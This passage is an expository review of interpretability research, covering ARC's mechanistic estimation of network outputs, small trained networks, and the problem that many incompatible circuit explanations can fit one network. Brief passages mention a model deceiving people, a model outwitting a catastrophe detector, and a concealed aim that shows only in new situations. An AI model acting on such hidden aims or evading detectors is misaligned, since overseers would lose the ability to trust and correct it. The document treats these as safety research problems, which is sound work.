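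The explaining algorithm would run alongside training and update the explanation as the weights change. If it took as long as training, the total cost would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

Another reason to watch the training is that the finished network may be impossible to understand. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond which outputs it gives. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but an algorithm that had followed the training could have recorded each structure as it formed.

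It is still unclear what such an explanation would contain. One idea is a short program that reproduces the network. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned without any human games, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights. But doing so takes as long as the original training. The ARC researcher suggests that an explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation, and adds that continued failure "will be a huge red flag".

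### Estimates for wide random networks

ARC's clearest success concerns untrained networks, which have no learned structure and need no explanation beyond their weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of layers of neurons, with weights drawn at random from a bell curve. The task is to use the weights of one such network to estimate the average of each output over inputs that also follow a bell curve.

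An algorithm can calculate the average output of a first-layer neuron from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without running the neuron. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum is then normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

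Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve exactly. But a neuron in a wide network adds up many small contributions, so the distribution of the total is still close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore start from a bell curve and track departures from it using *cumulants*, a family of statistics whose first order gives the means and second order gives the variances and covariances. All cumulants of third or higher order are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it.

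The algorithm, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to some order K through the network, layer by layer. It multiplies by the weights exactly and approximates each neuron's response with a polynomial. Covariance propagation is roughly the case K = 2. In a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so when K = 3, doubling n divides the error by eight.

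A simple version of the method fails because it drops higher powers of each neuron's variance. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers are negligible in a wide network. A neuron's own variance does not shrink with width, so dropping its higher powers causes an error that remains even in wide networks. Wu and colleagues therefore handle terms with repeated neurons separately and, for odd K, also track one extra total. When they left these corrections out, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

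They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict error tolerance, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial, but the experiments used the usual rule, which turns negative numbers into zero. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

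These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often do worse than sampling in actual running time, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware.

The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of a network with four hidden layers so that each output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability that the value exceeds 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, an event rarer than about 1 in 5,700 will probably never appear, and sampling does worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true probability even for events a hundred times rarer than that (about 1 in 570,000),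 and it beat sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

The result for random networks doesn't carry over directly to trained ones. Training can make a few specific high-order connections important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low orders will miss them. ARC hopes that an explanation could identify which ones to track. It has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the last set of weights is trained. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, from each stage of training to the next, has yet to be worked out.

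### A contest with sampling

ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026 to improve on these algorithms. Participants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average activation of every neuron in the last layer. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, or by one half if that share is smaller. The rules allow sampling, although the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

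According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase of the challenge used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling.

Many of the published entries replaced random inputs with evenly spread ones, because random inputs leave gaps and clusters, and errors cancel better when the inputs are spread evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling with such a set. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey made with the help of a language model, covers the published methods, including two by a group called Team Puffi. The table gives scores on the public test networks.

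| Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 6.47 |
| Evenly spread inputs (skye_nygaard) | 1.55 |
| Evenly spread inputs with a correction from the weights (Team Puffi) | 0.91 |
| Mechanistic estimate (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |

On 30 networks, Team Puffi's mechanistic method had 77% less error than ARC's cumulant propagation with K = 3, but it scored about two and a half times worse than ordinary sampling. Mechanistic reasoning was more useful as a supplement to sampling. The team's sampling entry also used an approximate calculation of what happens in the first nine layers, and this correction reduced its error by 17.6%.

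These figures come from participants, and the published methods are a heavily selected sample. According to the original post of *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of which had no public description. AIcrowd was still re-running the entries on unseen networks when it announced the second phase.

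The outcome is consistent with the theorem, which holds the depth fixed while the width grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/8 in these networks. Still, the first phase shows that sampling is hard to beat in deep networks, even when training has added no structure. For the second phase, which accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, the organisers chose networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, a ratio of 1/64, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

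### AlgZoo

ARC has also tried to explain very small trained networks by hand. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. An explanation has to yield a mechanistic estimate of the model's accuracy.

The smallest of the three that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It prefers the second position when a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. If a₀ and a₁ were always equal, the model would never be wrong. In four of the regions the two can differ without causing mistakes. In the other two they have to match, and they do to within about 1 part in 2,048. The model therefore errs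 only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal, which gives an estimated error rate of

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

The calculated rate is very close to the measured rate, and the calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. Under surprise accounting, the explanation totals about 40 bits, 22 of which come from the two close matches. ARC thinks this plausibly equals the amount of optimisation that produced the model, so it considers the model fully understood.

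The next model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. This is the largest model they believe they more or less understand, though they are less sure about it than about the smaller one.

Researchers have not yet found an explanation of this kind for a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They have worked out approximate roles for 5 of its 16 neurons. One holds the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. Others relate to the largest number when one particular position is left out. These values help identify the second-largest number because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second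 largest. With the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out either of the others still gives 9. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

By the usual standards of circuit research, this would be a promising partial explanation. ARC calls it incomplete because nobody has turned it into an estimate of the trained model's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers ignored the errors in their approximations. They would consider matching sampling on this model a major breakthrough.

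Commenters on ARC's post got further in describing the model. One found that three quantities explain the activations of four neurons well: the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that as the model reads the list, its hidden state follows a spiral whose angle encodes a position, with a smaller correction for whether the largest or second-largest number came first. Disabling almost any neuron badly damaged the model's accuracy. Neither commenter reported an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights. Both relied partly on observing the model's behavior, which is legitimate in most interpretability research but does not satisfy ARC's rule.

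### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

ARC mainly intends to use mechanistic estimates to make catastrophic behaviour rarer than testing can measure. Developers would build a detector C that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or harmless (0), and mechanistically estimate the average of C over many inputs. They would then adjust the model to reduce that estimate, while a second process searched for kinds of input that increase it.

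Ordinary training works from examples, so a very rare failure may never occur during training and so never affect the model. A mechanistic estimate could account for such a failure before it ever happened. Wu and colleagues tried training with their estimates on a toy problem, teaching a random network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

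The matching sampling principle would not be enough for this use. If a catastrophe has probability p, the variance of C is about p, so the principle allows an error of up to ε√p. With p at 10⁻¹⁸ and a million samples, that is 10⁻¹², a million times the probability. An estimator that always returned zero would satisfy the principle. ARC is relying on its further expectation that a method able to match sampling everywhere will far outperform sampling on trained networks. The rare-event results for random networks offer some support for this, but there is no comparable result for trained networks.

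Another difficulty is that no one can deduce from a model's weights which inputs it will receive, such as how often people will ask it for help with homework. The ARC researcher would allow developers to estimate the distribution of inputs from samples, because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to deceive them, but nothing has optimised the world's inputs in that way. Developers could then deduce how the model will behave on that distribution. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan.

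### Right answers for unusual reasons

The detector might also label some catastrophic actions harmless, and a model more capable than the detector could find them. ARC's proposed solution, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, starts with an explanation of why outputs are normally labelled harmless. A second detector then flags any input whose output is labelled harmless for a different reason.

ARC's standard illustration is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. The picture normally shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If someone has stolen it and put a photograph in front of the camera, the picture looks the same, but the usual explanation for it no longer applies. Developers would train the model to minimise

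average of max( C(M(x)), A(x) )

where M(x) is the model's output on input x. The model would do well only if its outputs looked harmless for the normal reason.

This is the least developed part of ARC's programme. According to the ARC researcher, nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher cannot explain how it would work and suspects that no one else at ARC can either. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC first tries to explain why models perform well. ARC still lacks a definition of when two outputs happen for the same reason. A model may also produce a harmless answer in an unusual way when a question is unfamiliar, and a detector that flagged all such answers would be of little use.

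### Trusting an explanation nobody can read

One objection is that an unreadable explanation doesn't explain anything to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to use regularities that a person can grasp, and an explanation as long as the network's weights may contain none. ARC's explanations might qualify under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, which ties understanding to prediction and other practical goals. ARC largely concedes the objection to the terminology, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

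The harder problem is that an explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing, because a person can't read it and ARC doesn't require the estimator to check it. Suppose a training procedure tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An algorithm that tracked the search can report this, but there may be no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. ARC considered a version in which the estimator doesn't have to rely on such reports. That version would multiply the running time by the size of the network, so a network with a billion weights would take about a billion times as long, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible.

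ARC answers that people should trust the procedure that produces the explanations, because a solution to the "train and explain" version would come with a guarantee of accuracy. This is reasonable in principle, since people already rely on calculations too long for anyone to read. But the guarantee would hold only on average over possible training runs, while a developer has to decide whether to release one particular model. It would also be weakest for very rare events, where an error of ε√p can be much larger than the event's probability p.

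Researchers can test an estimator on events that are rare but still measurable, and on small trained models like those in AlgZoo. Good results would justify some confidence in its estimates for events too rare to measure. They would not prove those estimates accurate, because researchers would still be extrapolating from cases that people have checked to cases that they haven't.

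## Why several explanations can fit the same network

An explanation can pass every test that researchers give it while rival explanations pass the same tests. Such cases lack what statisticians call *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine its value.

Suppose someone has taped two parcels together and wants to know the weight of each. The scale reads 10 kg, so they could weigh 3 and 7 kg, or 5 and 5, or any other pair that adds up to 10. Weighing the bundle a thousand times gives a more precise total but reveals nothing about the split. Finding the separate weights takes a different kind of evidence, such as weighing one parcel alone, or an extra assumption, such as that the parcels are identical. In general, a statistical model with unknown parameters θ is identifiable if

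θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

where P_θ is the distribution of data that the parameters θ predict. The parcels fail this condition because 3 and 7 predict the same reading as 5 and 5.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the definition of identifiability to its framework of questions, allowed explanations and errors. The task of explaining a network is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring differences the researcher has declared unimportant. This depends on the questions as well as the network, so asking better questions can make the task identifiable even when collecting more answers to the old ones cannot.

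### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a nearly complete list. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

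They searched it in the two ways researchers use on larger networks, starting either from circuits or from an algorithm. For the first, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, kept those that computed XOR without error, and tried to read each neuron in them as a logic gate. For the second, they took a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

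| Count in the XOR network | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Consistent readings in total | 45,543 |
| Algorithms that match perfectly | 2 of the 2 tried |
| Ways of placing those algorithms in the network | 159 |

A circuit has so many readings because a neuron's activation is a number, and someone has to decide which numbers count as "true". In a second XOR network, one neuron is most active when both inputs are false, less active when one is true, and least active when both are. With a cut-off at 0.321, the neuron means "neither input is true", and with a cut-off at −0.003, it means "the inputs are not both true". Either choice can lead to a consistent account of the later neurons. The circuit containing this neuron has 24 readings, and the whole network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings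 in total.

For the second network, Méloux and colleagues also tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity. Four matched perfectly, in 12 placements. Some of these matches differ very little. For example, "at least one is true, and not both" is logically equivalent to "not (both or neither)", and the two formulas match the same neurons with "true" and "false" exchanged. A less strict count would treat them as one explanation. But other matches use different neurons for the same step, or include a step that the simpler formulas lack, and relabelling can't remove those differences.

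The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

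Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once, expecting this to leave less spare capacity for each gate. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then didn't change significantly. Adding random noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but increased the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. More thorough training didn't solve the problem of multiple explanations either.

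Real networks are far larger and do far more, so these trends do not show how many explanations a language model has. Méloux and colleagues also studied a slightly more realistic case, a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which were small enough to search, they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

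Having several explanations is often harmless. Two explanations can be compatible because they describe different behaviours or different levels of detail, as accounts of organs and cells do in biology. Méloux and colleagues call explanations *incompatible* if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The explanations they count all answer the same question about the same network, so most of them conflict.

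### Explanations of random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method finds in one is spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists examples of this error for most of the field's tools. Maps that highlight the important parts of an image can look just as sensible after someone randomises the classifier's weights. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders extract apparently interpretable features from random transformers. Searches for circuits and for matching algorithms have also succeeded on random networks.

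The paper's demonstration uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, it reduces the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and checks whether each component correlates with the sentiment of the review. Some correlations are statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than 5% of the time. But among 200 components unrelated to sentiment, about ten would meet this standard by chance. A simple probe on the same random network also does better than guessing. Random weights still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews.

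A standard correction for multiple tests removes the spurious correlations. It would not have helped in the experiment with 1,000 sentences, where the misleading part was the comparison with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error.* The result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for the number.
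- *Misspecification.* Even the best allowed explanation fits badly, as when a researcher allows only straight directions but the network stores a variable along a curve.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between the measurement and the claim.* For example, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations and reports that the network computes sentiment.

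The demonstration with 300 sentences involves both estimation error and a mismatched claim. More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, and a comparison with random networks exposes many mismatched claims. Neither removes non-identifiability, because repeating a measurement can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same result.

### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

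One of the two sources of non-identifiability is *underspecification*, where the evidence is too weak to distinguish the explanations. It mainly affects methods that only observe a network, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, but it also affects maps of the pixels that are important to an image classifier. Researchers have altered images in ways that change the map almost at will while the classifier's output stays the same, which shows that the classifier's behaviour does not determine the map.

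With *overdetermination*, the network itself contains several mechanisms, each enough to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Researchers test a circuit by setting the nodes outside it to 0, so the circuit's predictions are unaffected by changes to any node it omits.

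| Circuit | Right on ordinary inputs? | Right when A is set to 1? | Right when B is set to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | No | No | No |
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three circuits predict the network's output perfectly on ordinary inputs: one with only node A, one with only node B, and one with both. The two single-node circuits are the smallest, but A and B play the same role in the network, so no preference that treats them identically can choose between them. If we set B to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the output correctly under all the interventions. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reject the single-node circuits for much the same reason.

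In language models, some of the redundancy appears only after part of the model is disabled. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer and found that another compensated, a form of self-repair. This was surprising because the models had not been trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. They also found that late blocks of neurons normally reduce the model's preference for the most likely next token.

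Self-repair makes a part look less important than it is. If an attention head adds 2 to the right answer's score but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for each head in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers had imperfect backup, so disabling them still had a small but noticeable effect. A backup that starts working only after damage makes it harder to find the cause of the model's normal behaviour by removing parts, but it is not itself a cause of that behaviour.

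### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that redundancy is also present in normal operation. They used GPT-2 and the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had studied. They found one circuit that did the task alone, then searched for another while penalizing the reuse of connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were right every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either. As the researchers repeated the search to collect 20 good circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

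One circuit found for the task has just three connections. None of the three is indispensable, because for each one there is another good circuit that leaves it out. The circuits for the task therefore do not all share a small essential core.

When Chen and colleagues removed either of the two large circuits and kept everything else, the model got only about 46% of the sentences right, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing one circuit leaves all but 96 of the other's connections in place, so the two evidently do not each do the task independently inside the intact model. One of them may work only when the rest of the network is removed, which never happens in normal use. A search through about 32,500 connections might then assemble a circuit that can do the task, even if the model does not do it that way.

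Two circuits can also look like different mechanisms but compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model has to repeat a sequence it has seen, varying only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and swapping activations between the conditions did not harm performance. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

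Even repeated searches under the same conditions gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many equivalent sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms. They did not look for differences between features inside a component, so their result does not rule those out.

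*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is less reassuring. It varied seven choices that a researcher could reasonably make when searching for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Both findings can be right, because changing the inputs is different from changing the method. Together they mean that finding two different circuits does not establish that there are two mechanisms, but researchers cannot assume there is only one without testing each circuit under the other's conditions.

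In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied a narrower question by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. The experiments used questions with an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer, Scar. Replacing the activations of all 12 neurons with their values from a question about Simba usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. For the Lion King question, four to eight of the neurons were enough to have this effect, depending on the model.

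In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 neurons together changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. A claim such as "these 12 neurons produce the answer" can therefore be true of the group even if no particular neuron is necessary. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more sure. This pattern is plausible, since a less certain answer should be easier to change, but it needs confirmation because Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results.

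### Features depend on the size of the dictionary

Circuits made of features are also ambiguous because researchers have to choose how many features a sparse autoencoder can learn. Many hoped that a large enough dictionary, the set of features an autoencoder learns, would contain the network's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether any dictionary is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be broken down further.

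One study trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added features improved the reconstruction of the activations, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already had that information, which was then counted twice. For example, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

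Small dictionaries are incomplete, but large ones can combine features that the network represents separately. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. Training adds a penalty of λ per unit of activation. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the penalty for representing a blue square with two features is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal needs a strength of only √2, so its penalty is about 1.4λ. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower penalty even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

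Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder expressed each feature as a combination of simpler ones, about four on average. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given a description of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions.

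The study covers only two models and no very large dictionaries, but it is good evidence against relying on larger dictionaries alone to find the true features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and say they are unsure whether the network has any basic units to find. "Blue" and "blue square" are compatible descriptions at different levels of detail. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the unit the network computes with.

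### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to run the same method on randomised networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test with the formula

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + number of copies)

If none of 20 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The method needs no new training, and some variants take no more computation than running the network once. In an experiment on parts of speech, probes on every layer of BERT seemed to succeed when compared with guessing, but only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random copies. The test shows that training matters to a result, but it can't be used to choose between two explanations that both beat the random copies.

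The comparison also has to suit the claim. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from a question about a different capital changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on this constant signal, but there is no evidence that it carries information about any particular city. The effect of zeroing the neurons therefore does not show that they store facts about capitals.

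A second remedy is to estimate uncertainty by repeating a search on different samples and reporting how much the explanation changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that most runs select. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees of stability, because exchanging a few examples for equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit that a search returns. These checks mostly take computing time, and researchers can reuse activations they have already recorded. But if several explanations fit equally well, repeating the search will not reduce them to one. An accurate report would then have to include the whole set, which is harder to use and to publish than a single diagram.

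The main remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. A researcher might permit only short programs, small circuits or linear directions. But this assumes that the true mechanism is one of the permitted kinds, and it may not be. Sutter and colleagues' dilemma about how complex a map to allow is an example. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always narrow them down to one either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

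The main remedy for overdetermination is to ask more questions, especially about interventions. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In the example with nodes A and B, one well-chosen intervention was enough to reject each single-node circuit. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate two mechanisms, and measuring a wide range of interventions accurately takes many runs. Even trying every intervention of one type may not be enough. XOR has four possible inputs, so interchange interventions allow only 16 pairs of inputs, and several algorithms matched on all of them.

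### Whether uniqueness matters

Some researchers see no need for a single explanation. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it, so two explanations that do this equally well are both good. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. People can apply classical mechanics without deciding between them. Chen and colleagues take a similar position on circuits. They consider each circuit meaningful as one of many ways to carry out the task, but object to calling any of them *the* mechanism.

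Others regard uniqueness as part of understanding. Someone who holds 45,543 conflicting explanations of a network with seven neurons outside the input layer can hardly claim to know how it works. Psychologists have found that people prefer one coherent explanation and are uncomfortable without a definite answer, but this preference is no evidence that a unique explanation exists. A stronger argument for uniqueness is that anyone who believes a network really implements a particular algorithm needs evidence that favours that algorithm over the alternatives, which identifiability provides.

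Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for researchers who want a single explanation. Researchers could require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. They could also require it to pass several kinds of test at several levels of detail, as theories in neuroscience do. Méloux and colleagues do not claim that these criteria will always leave only one explanation, which may not be achievable.

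The pragmatic view is convincing when the rival explanations agree on everything that people will use them for. The two versions of mechanics meet this condition because they are mathematically equivalent. Explanations of a network usually agree only on the inputs and interventions that someone has tried. For example, an engineer may attribute a harmful behaviour to one mechanism when a second mechanism is also sufficient to produce it. The engineer's explanation may predict every ordinary output correctly, but the behaviour will continue after the first mechanism is removed. Similarly, an auditor may have two explanations of a model's good conduct, one of which includes a concealed aim that would affect behaviour only in situations that have not yet arisen. If both explanations fit all the evidence, the auditor needs to find a test for which they predict different results before anyone relies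 on the model.

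## Whether one form of explanation can serve every use

An engineer who wants to remove a harmful mechanism and an auditor who suspects a concealed aim ask different questions about the same network, but they might still be able to use the same form of explanation. A shared form would let researchers compare any two explanations on one scale and build on each other's results. Researchers have proposed at least three ways to unify the field like this.

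### The case for a single form

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that as a network learns during training to handle new data, it develops internal structures that compress information about the world. In their view, such a network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour. They also conjecture that people can understand this explanation once they find it, a view they call *explanatory optimism*. If so, the network's own algorithm would be the natural form of explanation, and everyone could use it. An engineer would change the faulty step, an auditor would check what each step is for, and a scientist would learn how the network solves problems that people can't.

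Knowing an algorithm doesn't always let someone predict what it will do. The rule in the Collatz conjecture takes a minute to learn, but nobody has proved where it leads from every starting number. The algorithm in a large network may also be too long for a person to follow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts.

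Somani, who verified the circuit that closes quotations, proposes *debuggability* as the common goal. Someone debugging a language model would locate the mechanism behind a behaviour, change it without damaging anything else, and then certify that the change works on every input in a stated range. Locating a mechanism properly includes searching for counterexamples, such as an input where the behaviour occurs while the mechanism is inactive.

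Somani argues that debuggability subsumes two older goals, readable explanations and scientific understanding. A readable explanation that fails under intervention doesn't let anyone control the network, and scientists can understand a mechanism without being able to repair it or check the repair. Somani compares the certificates to those for a web browser, where engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely but not that the browser will never crash.

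Restricting the guarantee to a stated range of inputs makes the goal more realistic but excludes some users. Someone worried about a rare catastrophe would want a guarantee covering all the text a large model might receive, which Somani rules out. A scientist may want to know why many networks learn the same mechanism, and repairing one network doesn't answer that question. Somani also expects the result to be a patchwork of local programs, meaningful directions and verified circuits, so even this one goal would require several kinds of explanation.

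Jacob Hilton of ARC has suggested that the goal of matching sampling could define the field. Under his proposal, a network counts as explained once a mechanistic estimate of its average output does at least as well as sampling. The test gives a number, applies to any output that a program can measure, and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It also shows when an explanation is less complete than it sounds, as with the partial account of the 432-parameter model in AlgZoo.

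But an explanation can pass this test even if nobody can read it. That might not matter to an engineer, because ARC hopes to train models directly against such estimates, without anyone having to find the fault. But a scientist who hoped to learn from the network would have nothing to study.

### The case for several forms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws on the philosopher Angela Potochnik's view that the right description of a system depends on what the description is for. In the scheme of questions, explanations and errors, this purpose determines the questions in μ. Describing a network requires questions about its normal activity, predicting its behavior requires questions about new kinds of input, and controlling it requires questions about interventions.

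People can reasonably disagree about which questions matter. But once someone has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure, which explanation has the lowest average error depends on the network, not on opinion, although several may tie.

An explanation chosen to do well on everyone's questions can serve each user worse than one chosen for that user alone. Suppose a circuit has an error of 0.1 on an engineer's questions and 0.5 on a forecaster's, while a statistical estimate has an error of 0.5 on the engineer's and 0.1 on the forecaster's. A compromise has an error of 0.25 on both. If both sets of questions count equally, the compromise has the lowest average error, 0.25 compared with 0.3 for each of the others. But the engineer would do better with the circuit and the forecaster with the estimate.

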